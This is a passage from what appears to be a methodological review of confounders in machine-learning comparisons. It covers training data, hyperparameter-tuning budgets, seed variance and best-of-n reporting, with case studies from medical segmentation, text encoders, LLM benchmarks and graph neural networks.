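It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the transformer. In a test on the development sets, PrimusV2 scored 88.9% with its transformer blocks and 84.0% without them, while the original Primus fell from about 88% to 20% when its blocks were removed. PrimusV2's convolutions can thus achieve most of its score alone, although the transformer adds about 5 points. With a larger convolutional part, the network scored 89.1% with the transformer and 87.5% without it, and the second figure matches the default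 nnU-Net. Wald and colleagues chose the smaller convolutional part because they wanted the transformer to make a measurable contribution.

Convolutional networks remain strong. In December 2025, Roy and colleagues reported that their new convolutional network averaged 88.0% on four data sets, compared with 81.3% to 86.0% for three older transformers, all trained from scratch. They did not include PrimusV2. A November 2026 review, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, still calls nnU-Net the de facto standard for medical segmentation studies.

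### ModernBERT and an older text encoder

In language research, training data is often the confounding factor. Text encoders turn text into numerical representations for tasks such as classification and search. The best-known is BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another.

RoBERTa, from 2019, kept essentially the same architecture as BERT but dropped the next-sentence prediction task, used more text and improved the optimization. It scored higher than BERT, an early sign that BERT had been undertrained. Any newer architecture that had beaten BERT's original scores then had to be compared with a stronger baseline. RoBERTa's gain came from both better training and more data.

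DeBERTaV3, from 2021, combines a different training objective with the attention mechanism of the original DeBERTa, which treats a word's content and its position separately. ModernBERT, from 2024, uses newer components, many of them meant to make it faster. For example, some layers let each word draw only on nearby words, which takes less computation. ModernBERT's designers reported higher scores than DeBERTaV3's on several benchmarks, but they did not disclose their training data in detail.

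Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, removed the difference in training data by training ModernBERT on the same public collection of French text, 275 billion tokens in size, as existing French versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3. They tuned each model's fine-tuning settings for every task and averaged five runs.

| Task | RoBERTa design | ModernBERT | DeBERTaV3 design |
|---|---|---|---|
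| Finding names in text (F1) | 91.99 | 92.03 | 93.40 |
| Answering questions (F1) | 80.39 | 81.34 | 83.04 |
| Answering questions (exact match) | 61.35% | 61.47% | 64.29% |
| Classifying product reviews | 95.07% | 95.18% | 95.63% |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 92.00% | 92.79% | 93.06% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 81.75% | 83.28% | 84.82% |

The DeBERTaV3 model scored highest on every task. It led by 1.7 points in question answering, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. That lead is several times the variation between runs, but its lead of 0.27 points on paraphrases could be chance. ModernBERT also beat the RoBERTa model on every task, though sometimes by about 0.1 points or less.

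Changing the training data had only a small effect. Antoun and colleagues trained a second ModernBERT on a larger, carefully filtered French collection. It did slightly better than the first on exact answers and on judging implications, and slightly worse on the other four measures. It still scored lower than the DeBERTaV3 model. The French experiment could not include the data that ModernBERT's designers used, so those data might still explain its higher scores in English.

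This comparison controls for the training text but doesn't isolate the architecture, because the models also had different training objectives. ModernBERT learned to predict the 30% of tokens hidden in each text. DeBERTaV3 uses replaced token detection, in which a second model fills some positions with plausible substitutes and the main model classifies each token as original or replaced. The main model therefore gets a training signal from every position. DeBERTaV3's lead could come from this objective, its attention mechanism or both. Training ModernBERT with replaced token detection would help separate the two effects.

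ModernBERT also made more than three passes through the data, a trillion tokens in total, while the DeBERTaV3 model made only one. Extra passes normally help, so this probably favored ModernBERT, which makes DeBERTaV3's lead more convincing.

However, DeBERTaV3 had the advantage of more computation. Its single pass took about 2,700 GPU-hours, compared with 1,300 for ModernBERT's trillion tokens. ModernBERT trained about 7.5 times as fast per token. It is also faster in use, and Antoun and colleagues recommend it where speed matters. But the speed comparison is confounded too, since they attribute much of the difference to software techniques that nobody had yet added to DeBERTa, such as skipping the blank padding in short texts.

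ModernBERT was less reliable to fine-tune. In several question-answering runs, only the ModernBERT models failed to learn the task, and their results depended strongly on the learning rate. A comparison that used only one learning rate could therefore underestimate ModernBERT, though Antoun and colleagues did tune it.

### Training on the test task in large language models

Researchers usually can't retrain competing large language models on the same data, because it would cost too much and developers often keep their training data private. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a cheaper way to reduce the differences in training data. They compared 56 base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as chatbots, with 70 million to 70 billion weights.

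They were concerned about what they call training on the test task. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the text by how much it improves benchmark scores. Both are legitimate ways to make a model more useful, unlike training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. But either can make the model look better than a rival that hasn't had the same preparation.

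Reports on language models began to mention such practices in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore compared models trained before and after November 2023, and got similar results when they moved the cutoff by a few months. They used two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems).

Newer models often use more computation, so the researchers first had to account for that. They estimated each model's pretraining computation as

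*C* ≈ 6*WD*

where *W* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. They then fitted this formula to the models' accuracy *A*:

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* is the point at which models begin to beat it. Above this point, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log *C*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is the remaining error. The important coefficient is θ, which estimates how far newer models lead older ones that used the same amount of computation.

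The newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same exercises, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the exercises than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer models had already had similar practice.

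Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the exercises. The copies led the unmodified models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After both groups received the same fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one. In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which option the model rates as the most likely continuation. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, with computation held equal.

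| Benchmark | Completion format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the large multiple-choice gaps before fine-tuning are statistically significant. Changing the format of a question doesn't change the knowledge it requires, so most of the newer models' lead seems to come from being better at multiple-choice tests. This also makes it unlikely that they had simply memorized the test questions.

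Equal scores after fine-tuning don't prove that the models were equally capable before it, since fine-tuning could hide other differences between them. The formula also counts only the computation used in pretraining, not the cost of running the model afterward. Newer models are often smaller and trained on more text, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, for a similar amount of pretraining computation. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't measure later progress.

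The coefficient θ combines everything that changed between the two generations, including the data, the training recipe and any design changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The gap nearly vanishes after equal practice, which suggests that design changes added little on these benchmarks at equal computation, unless another change cancelled out their benefit. Measuring the effect of design directly would require training the old and new designs on the same data.

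## Random variation and reporting the best of many runs

Two training runs with the same architecture, data and recipe usually get slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. This favors whoever runs more experiments, because papers tend to report the best run.

### One hundred runs of ResNet-50

Wightman and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-50 with their 300-epoch recipe, A2, changing only the random seed. They scored each network at the end of training on the usual ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-V2, a separate set with the same categories.

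| Test set | Photographs | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 79.72% | 0.10 | 79.50% | 79.98% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 67.99% | 0.23 | 67.39% | 68.69% |

Someone who published only the best run would report 0.26 points more than the average without having improved anything. Wightman and colleagues found only a limited correlation between the networks' scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and a different seed came first on each set. A network that was really better should do well on both, so much of a lucky seed's advantage seems to apply only to the photographs on which it was measured.

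The scores published in "ResNet strikes back" are slightly higher than its training recipes achieve on average. The paper used seed 0 for its other experiments, and with recipe A2 that seed scored 79.85%, or 0.13 points above the average. About one run in ten would do that well. Comparing six or seven equally good settings on one seed and keeping the best would produce roughly the same gain. With A1, the 600-epoch recipe, seed 0 scored 80.38%, while ten seeds averaged 80.24%. Using the average reduces A1's gain over the old PyTorch score from 4.3 points to 4.1, which is still nearly 30 times the standard deviation between runs.

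Random variation matters more for small leads. If two networks have the same standard deviation σ between runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 σ. For A1, σ is 0.14, so a lead has to be at least about 0.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. ResNet-50-D's 0.3-point lead over ResNet-50 under A1 could therefore be due to chance.

### The expected best of *n* runs

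If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *n* runs has the expected value

E[best of *n*] = μ + *c*ₙσ

*c*ₙ = ∫ *z* · *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw falls below *z*. Φ(*z*) is raised to the power *n* − 1 because the other *n* − 1 draws must all fall below *z* for it to be the best score. The factor *n* appears because any of the *n* runs could be the best.

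| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*ₙ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The formula predicts a best score of 79.72 + 2.51 × 0.10 = 79.97% for the 100 runs of ResNet-50. The actual best was 79.98%, so chance alone can explain the top run.

### How more tuning raises the best score

The same mathematics applies when researchers try *n* configurations of a model and keep the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best validation score for every number of trials, and they derived it without assuming a normal distribution. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that one trial scores *v* or less. All *n* trials score *v* or less with probability *F*(*v*)ⁿ, so

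E[best of *n*] = Σᵥ *v* [*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *F*(*v*⁻)ⁿ]

where *F*(*v*⁻) is the probability of scoring strictly less than *v*. Researchers can estimate *F* from the trials they have already run, so the calculation requires no further training.

Suppose two groups tune identical models, one with 5 trials and the other with 50, and the scores of individual trials have a standard deviation of one point. Their expected best scores are 1.16 and 2.25 points above the average, so the second group's model appears to be about 1.1 points better.

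This example assumes that the trials are independent, as they are when researchers choose settings at random. The formula doesn't exactly describe searches that build on earlier results, such as Vizier's or tuning by hand. It also assumes normally distributed scores, but tuning often produces many scores close to the best possible one and some far below it. If the scores were spread evenly over a fixed range, still with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between 5 and 50 trials would be only about 0.5 points.

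The ranking of two different models can also depend on how many trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple older method) and a convolutional network on rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 trials, and the convolutional network had the higher expected score with more.

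Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning lay behind some published scores. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, they expected a simple word-overlap baseline to match its published score after trying about 2 hyperparameter settings, and the newly proposed model after about 20. With more trials, all the models did substantially better than published, and their ranking changed. These estimates depend on the ranges of settings that Dodge and colleagues chose, because the original paper did not describe its search. Such omissions were common. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

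Their estimate of the expected best score is itself slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. It treats the trials as if one could draw the same trial several times, which makes the top scores appear less often. Tang and colleagues instead averaged the best score over every possible set of *n* different trials out of the *B* that researchers ran:

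E[best of *n*] ≈ Σⱼ [C(*j* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*B*, *n*)] *v*₍ⱼ₎

Here *v*₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*th-lowest score, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In a simulation with 25 trials, the original estimate ranked a simple network above an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually better at those budgets. Resampling the trials, the usual way to put error bars on the estimate, gave intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 trials.

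### Real improvements and lucky ones

Better settings and lucky runs can both raise the best score in a search over settings, but only the gains from better settings persist when the model is retrained and tested on new data. Choosing settings because they happen to suit a particular validation set overfits to that set, even though the network was not trained on it.

Suppose that differences between settings make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and luck makes them vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 point. The best of 50 trials should then score 2.25 points above the average, but on average only 0.8²/1² = 64% of this gain, or 1.4 points, comes from better settings. The other 0.8 points would disappear, on average, if someone retrained the model with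 the same settings and tested it on new data.

Retraining with new seeds removes the advantage of a lucky seed, and testing on data that nobody used for tuning removes the advantage of a chance fit to the validation data. The comparison is still unfair if one model was tuned over more trials than the other. Even if all of the gain from 50 trials is real, a competing model that had 5 trials might gain as much from another 45.

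Melis and colleagues made this check on their retuned language models by retraining them with new seeds at the best settings the tuner had found. The tuner's best runs had validation perplexities only about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If the roughly 1,500 trials for the four-layer LSTM had differed only by luck, the best would have been more than three standard deviations better. Most of the improvement from tuning was therefore real.

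They also measured how much scores vary for reasons other than the settings:

- Changing the seed, together with small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, moved perplexity by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2.
- Rounding alone had almost as large an effect, so fixing the seed did not make a run repeatable. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary, and tiny differences grow during training.
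- The limited size of the validation and test texts added about 0.12 to 0.3.

They used these figures to estimate that a gap is reliable only if it is about 1.0 or more. With 24 million weights, the best LSTM beat the highway network by 3.9, well above that threshold. It beat the searched cell by only 1.4, and the LSTM was tried at three depths and the cell at one. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4, the best of three equally good models would gain about 0.3 by luck, which would reduce the lead to about 1.1, just above the threshold.

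### Data sets that can't separate the models

The data set also affects how large a gap has to be. Isensee and colleagues compared medical segmentation data sets by how well they distinguish between methods:

suitability = (standard deviation between methods) / (standard deviation within a method)

The numerator is how much the methods' average Dice scores on the data set vary. The denominator is how much each method's score varies across the five test parts, averaged over the methods. A ratio below one means that scores typically vary more between test parts than between methods.

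| Data set | Scans | Between methods | Within a method | Ratio | Ratio without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| BraTS (brain tumors) | 1,251 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| LiTS (liver tumors) | 131 | 3.80 | 2.89 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| KiTS (kidney tumors) | 489 | 9.03 | 2.07 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
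| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 360 | 2.52 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 4.77 |

BTCV falls below one mainly because it has only 30 scans. Each test part has six, so one difficult scan can noticeably lower the average. BraTS has plenty of scans and little variation within a method, but nearly all the methods score about the same on it. Papers that introduced new methods tested them on a median of three data sets, and in several of these papers BTCV or BraTS made up at least half of the tests.

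Isensee and colleagues recommend KiTS, AMOS and ACDC, but the ratio depends heavily on which methods they included. Three networks trained with the rival software Auto3DSeg did very badly on some data sets, which increased the variation between methods. Without these networks, only AMOS keeps a high ratio, while ACDC is barely above one and BraTS and LiTS also fall below one.

A data set with a ratio below one can still be useful. The variation within a method comes from different scans, not different seeds, so comparing two methods part by part can remove much of it.

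Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, developed a similar ratio for language-model benchmarks. They divided the range of scores across models by the variation among a single model's last few checkpoints (versions saved during training). To test whether checkpoints can substitute for repeated runs, they trained 20 models with a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between checkpoints (*R*² of 0.82 and 0.86), so developers can roughly estimate the noise between runs from the checkpoints of one run.

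For models of this size, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 1.2 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Heineman and colleagues then compared models trained on different text collections and checked whether small models' scores predicted which of two larger models would score higher. On GSM8K, the predictions were right only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. A finer-grained score can make such a noisy benchmark useful for small models. When the researchers instead scored the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, the ratio rose to 7.0 and the predictions were right 77% of the time.

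### Random variation in language-model tests

Language models add another source of chance. They usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measures this variation on small mathematics benchmarks. One of them, AIME 2024, has 30 problems from an American high-school contest, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Across 20 runs of each of nine models, the paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

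They then retested models whose developers had used reinforcement learning to improve R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
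| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained this way from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Reporting the best of several runs could easily produce a false gain. By the expected-maximum formula, someone who ran the original R1-Distill ten times on AIME 2024 would expect a best score of about 28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 = 36.1%, nearly FastCuRL's average.

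Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's random answers

Averaging many answers to each question reduces only the second term. Researchers can reduce the first without writing more questions by comparing two models question by question, since similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant in a simple comparison. Either pairing the questions or averaging the answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

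Neither method covers the randomness of training. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds and warns that these can't show whether two models differ. Those seeds affected only the test of an already trained model, which always gave its most probable answer. Seeds can matter more when researchers retrain the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that fine-tuning with different seeds caused about twice as much variation as the usual error bars suggest. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), text-similarity scores on a 100-point scale had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 between fine-tuning runs, so a one-point lead between two single runs is weak evidence that one model is better.

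The effect of a change can vary less between runs than the scores do. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights using three random seeds, both with and without an extra early stage of training on artificial data. Without that stage, the average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so its benefit is clear even with three seeds.

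Most comparisons of pretraining at this scale still use one seed per method. *SPICE* (2026), which introduces a way to train language models across many computers, defends this choice by arguing that the saved computation can go into tuning. That is reasonable when a poorly tuned baseline could cause a much larger error than the seed, but it is riskier when the gains are small. *SPICE* cites a study of similar methods in which the loss had a standard deviation of up to 0.011 over four seeds. With that much variation, the losses of two single runs would have to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be statistically significant.

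Repeated runs are still possible with larger models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its main pretraining comparisons, with models of up to 3.1 billion weights. In one configuration, training failed with one of the three seeds, a failure that a single run could easily have missed.

Researchers can train smaller models with many more seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses 30 training seeds to compare two architectures for agents that act in a simulated grid world. The researchers fixed the rule for choosing most of the seeds before the main study began, so they could not pick those seeds afterward for their good results.

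## When tuning an old model changes its design

New seeds and fresh test data can confirm that a retrained model's higher score is real, but not that the model still has its old design. Anyone who concludes from a tie that the newer architecture added nothing is assuming that the old design hasn't changed. That assumption is very nearly true for ResNet-50. In graph learning, however, researchers have treated extra connections and layers as settings to tune, and on some data sets these additions account for most of the improvement.

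### Three standards for the same model

Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding when a retrained model is still the same model. There are at least three possible standards:

- Same computation: the finished network applies the same operations in the same order and at the same size, and only the values of its weights differ.
- Same core operation: other parts may change, but the network still combines information in its characteristic way, such as by convolution.
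- Parts of the period: researchers may add only components that already existed when the model came out.

Each standard supports a different conclusion. If the computation is the same, a higher score means earlier researchers undertrained the old design. If only the core operation is the same, a tie with the newer model means the newer model's core operation isn't necessary for that score. If all the added parts date from the old model's time, its designers could have built the better version.

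Wightman and colleagues applied the same-computation standard to ResNet-50. They excluded SE-ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-D because these variants usually score higher even with the same training. They also excluded earlier results that relied on a changed architecture or image size. Their network differs from the 2015 design only in where some blocks shrink the image. ResNet-50-D would meet the two looser standards, since it still uses convolution and only rearranges kinds of layers that existed in 2015.

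The period standard makes sense for a network's parts but not for its training. Mixup, CutMix and the LAMB optimizer all appeared after 2015, so applying the standard strictly would rule out the retrained ResNet-50 even though its computation is the same as the original's.

The LSTMs that Melis and colleagues retuned are a borderline case. Their networks could include a projection layer, which shrinks the recurrent cell's output before the network predicts the next word. This layer slightly changes what the LSTM computes but leaves its gates and running summary the same.

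### Message passing and attention over all nodes

The standards matter most for graph networks. The items in a graph are called nodes, and each layer of a message-passing network updates a list of numbers, *h*, that describes each node. The best-known example is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced:

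*h*ᵥ′ = σ(Σᵤ *h*ᵤ*W* / √(*d*ᵤ*d*ᵥ))

The sum runs over node *v* and its neighbors, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, *d* is a node's number of links plus one, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Information travels one link per layer, so a node's output in a three-layer network can depend only on nodes up to three links away.

Two other classic designs change how a node combines this information. GraphSAGE has one weight matrix for the node itself and another for the average of its neighbors. The graph attention network, or GAT, learns how much weight to give each neighbor.

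A graph transformer instead uses attention over all nodes, so two distant nodes can exchange information in a single layer. The drawback is that the number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Many graph transformers also contain message-passing layers.

### Classic graph networks against graph transformers

Papers on graph transformers had often reported large leads over classic graph neural networks. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) retuned three of these classic networks, GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, on 18 data sets where the task is to classify nodes, such as sorting the papers in a citation network by topic. They also retrained seven graph transformers, searching the same ranges for the settings that both kinds of network share and the original papers' ranges for the rest.

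The search covered the learning rate, the dropout rate, the network's width, the number of layers (usually from one to ten), and whether to include normalization or residual connections. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range. Luo and colleagues took the search space from the paper on Polynormer, one of the rival transformers, rather than designing it to suit the classic networks.

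A classic network ranked first on 17 of the 18 data sets, and GCN ranked first on ten of those. GCN's accuracy rose from 81.60% to 85.10% on Cora, a small citation network, and from 89.65% to 93.99% on Computer, a network of products that people buy together. The exception was Roman-Empire, where Polynormer scored 92.66% and the best classic network scored 91.27%.

Retuning also helped some of the transformers. On the social network pokec, SGFormer rose from 73.76% to 82.44%, though GCN reached 86.33%. Both sides were retuned, so this comparison is better evidence than one that uses the transformers' published scores.

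Still, the result is closer to a tie than "17 of 18" makes it sound. On 11 of the 17 data sets, the best classic network led the best retrained transformer by less than half a point, and repeated runs often vary by that much. The clearest win was on ogbn-proteins, a network of proteins, where GAT scored 85.0 and the best transformer 79.9.

The classic networks may also have had a slightly wider hyperparameter search. On three of the four largest graphs, GCN's final learning rate is not among the values the paper lists for the search.

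### How much of the improvement is training

Luo and colleagues describe their changes as slight hyperparameter tuning, but their ablations of the tuned networks only partly support that description. The table shows GCN's results, in percent. The scores for Minesweeper measure how well the network ranks nodes of one class above nodes of the other.

| Data set | Earlier score | Tuned | Without normalization | Without dropout | Without residual connections |
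|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.60 | 85.10 | Not used | 83.46 | Not used |
| Computer | 89.65 | 93.99 | 92.60 | 93.78 | Not used |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.74 | 73.53 | 71.53 | 72.06 | 72.91 |
| pokec | 75.45 | 86.33 | 85.21 | 84.47 | 79.59 |
| Minesweeper | 89.75 | 97.86 | 96.94 | 94.28 | 86.45 |
| Roman-Empire | 73.69 | 91.27 | 90.53 | 85.10 | 74.84 |

On Cora, the tuned GCN has neither normalization nor residual connections, so the whole 3.5-point gain comes from ordinary settings. The same is true of the gains on two other citation networks, CiteSeer and PubMed, and on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages. GCN ranked first on all four, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. These four results are the best evidence that earlier researchers had undertuned GCN.

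Even the Cora result doesn't strictly meet the same-computation standard. Kipf and Welling used 16 numbers to describe each document in the hidden layer, and the tuned GCN uses 512. They too had treated this width as a hyperparameter, so changing it is consistent with their practice. But part of the gain may come from the larger network, and isolating the effect of training would require keeping the size fixed, as Melis and colleagues did for their LSTMs.

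On Computer, the model loses 1.4 of the 4.3 points gained when normalization is removed, so most of the improvement again seems to come from ordinary settings. But on Roman-Empire, it loses 16.4 of the 17.6 points gained when the residual connections are removed.

The drop to 74.84% without residual connections probably exaggerates what they add, because the network wasn't retuned after they were removed. The tuned network for Roman-Empire has nine layers, a depth that may suit it only because it has residual connections. If researchers retuned it without them, it might do best with fewer layers and score much higher.

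### Whether the original GCN had residual connections

Luo and colleagues point out that the original GCN paper already used residual connections. If so, adding them would be part of using the old model properly. The paper does include them, but only in an appendix on deeper networks, and in a different form. Kipf and Welling added a node's old description to the layer's output unchanged:

*h*ᵥ′ = σ(Σᵤ *h*ᵤ*W* / √(*d*ᵤ*d*ᵥ)) + *h*ᵥ

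They found that networks with more than seven layers could be hard to train without residual connections. But two or three layers worked best on their data, and their main model had two layers and no residual connections.

Luo and colleagues multiply the old description by a new weight matrix, *W*ᵣ, and add it inside σ. Leaving out normalization and dropout, their layer is

*h*ᵥ′ = σ(*h*ᵥ*W*ᵣ + Σᵤ *h*ᵤ*W* / √(*d*ᵤ*d*ᵥ))

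This gives the node its own weights, separate from those for its neighbors, a feature that otherwise distinguishes GraphSAGE from GCN. The two designs then differ mainly in how they average the neighbors.

The scores on Roman-Empire fit this reading. Each node is a word in the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire, and links join words that are adjacent or grammatically related. Linked words often belong to different classes, so a plain GCN, which mixes a word's description with those of its neighbors, can lose the information that sets the word apart. In earlier papers, GraphSAGE scored 85.74% and GCN 73.69%. After tuning, GraphSAGE scored 91.06% without residual connections, and GCN scored 91.27%. The 12-point gap between them disappeared once GCN, like GraphSAGE, had separate weights for the node itself.

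Kipf and Welling had tested a layer of nearly this form, with separate weights for the node and its neighbors. It scored 80.0% on Cora, compared with 81.5% for the layer they chose, and it was also worse on CiteSeer and PubMed. They presented the two as different models, so the tuned GCN on Roman-Empire is a new design by the same-computation standard. It meets the other two standards because it still passes messages only along the graph's links, and because residual connections and both kinds of normalization existed by September 2016, when the GCN paper appeared.

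Treating residual connections as a training aid is easier to justify when they make a deep network trainable. *DeepGCNs* (2019) compares networks with and without them on a protein data set. With 3 layers, GCN scored 97.8% without residual connections and 97.9% with them. With 28 layers, the scores were 41.0% and 90.6%. The main benefit of the connections for GCN was therefore to keep training from failing in the deep network. However, EdgeConv, a message-passing network, scored about 99% at every depth, with or without them.

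### Adding a transformer's other parts

For their next study, Luo and colleagues changed the old networks much more. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, turned to tasks that mostly concern whole graphs, such as predicting a molecule's properties. They allowed six additions to three classic networks, GCN, GIN and GatedGCN:

- Edge features, which describe the links, such as the type of a chemical bond.
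- Normalization.
- Dropout.
- Residual connections.
- A feed-forward network after each message-passing step, which processes each node separately. Luo and colleagues took this idea from graph transformers.
- Positional encodings, extra inputs that describe a node's place in the graph.

The search treated each addition as a hyperparameter. The enhanced networks ranked in the top three on all 14 data sets and first on eight. The retrained transformers did no better than in their original papers, so Luo and colleagues used the published scores.

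On ZINC, a dataset of molecules, GCN's average error fell from 0.367 to 0.076, while the best transformer's was 0.057. Removing the feed-forward network raised GCN's error to 0.132, removing positional encodings raised it to 0.127, and removing edge features raised it to 0.135. Removing residual connections raised it the most, to 0.159.

The enhanced GCN doesn't count as the 2016 model under the period standard, because its feed-forward network comes from the 2017 transformer and its positional encodings are newer still. Kipf and Welling also acknowledged that their design didn't naturally support edge features.

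The study is therefore weak evidence that GCN had been undertrained, but good evidence that networks without attention over all nodes can match most of those with it on these benchmarks. Graph transformers combined this attention with feed-forward networks, positional encodings and other improvements. The study isolated the effect of attention by adding the other parts to message-passing networks, much as Isensee and colleagues isolated the effect of the Mamba layers in U-Mamba by removing them.

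In *Are Graph Transformers Necessary?*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) split a graph into parts and add to each part a "fractal node" linked to all the part's other nodes. Information can then take a shortcut through the added node. They report that message-passing networks with fractal nodes match or beat graph transformers. They give the altered network a new name and present it as a new method. Luo and colleagues also changed the design, but they present their result as the unrealized potential of classic networks.

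### Where message passing ends and attention begins

Even a model's core operation can be hard to define. Joshi (2025) shows in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that a transformer's attention is mathematically a form of message passing on a graph in which every node is linked to every other. GAT already uses attention, but only between neighbors. The clearest remaining distinction is whether messages travel only along the links in the data. Fractal nodes blur that distinction too, because they add links that aren't in the data.

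The rest of the network can also come to resemble a newer architecture. The base network in *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) alternates a message-passing step with a feed-forward step, each with a residual connection. A transformer block has the same layout, with attention in place of message passing.

These choices affect any count of which family is ahead. Ritzert counted the leading methods on data sets with results from at least five papers, giving each data set equal weight. Methods that tied for first place shared that data set's weight.

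| Tasks | Message-passing networks lead | Graph transformers lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Classifying nodes | 52.8% | 30.0% |
| Whole graphs | 43.0% | 49.6% |

Other methods, including language models and older techniques such as boosting, led on the remaining data sets. The overall pattern had been stable for two years by October 2026, so transformers have not come to dominate graph learning as they have language. Message passing may lead in classifying nodes partly because attention over all nodes needs so much computation and memory that it is hard to use on large graphs. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, two of the seven transformers ran out of memory on the two largest graphs.

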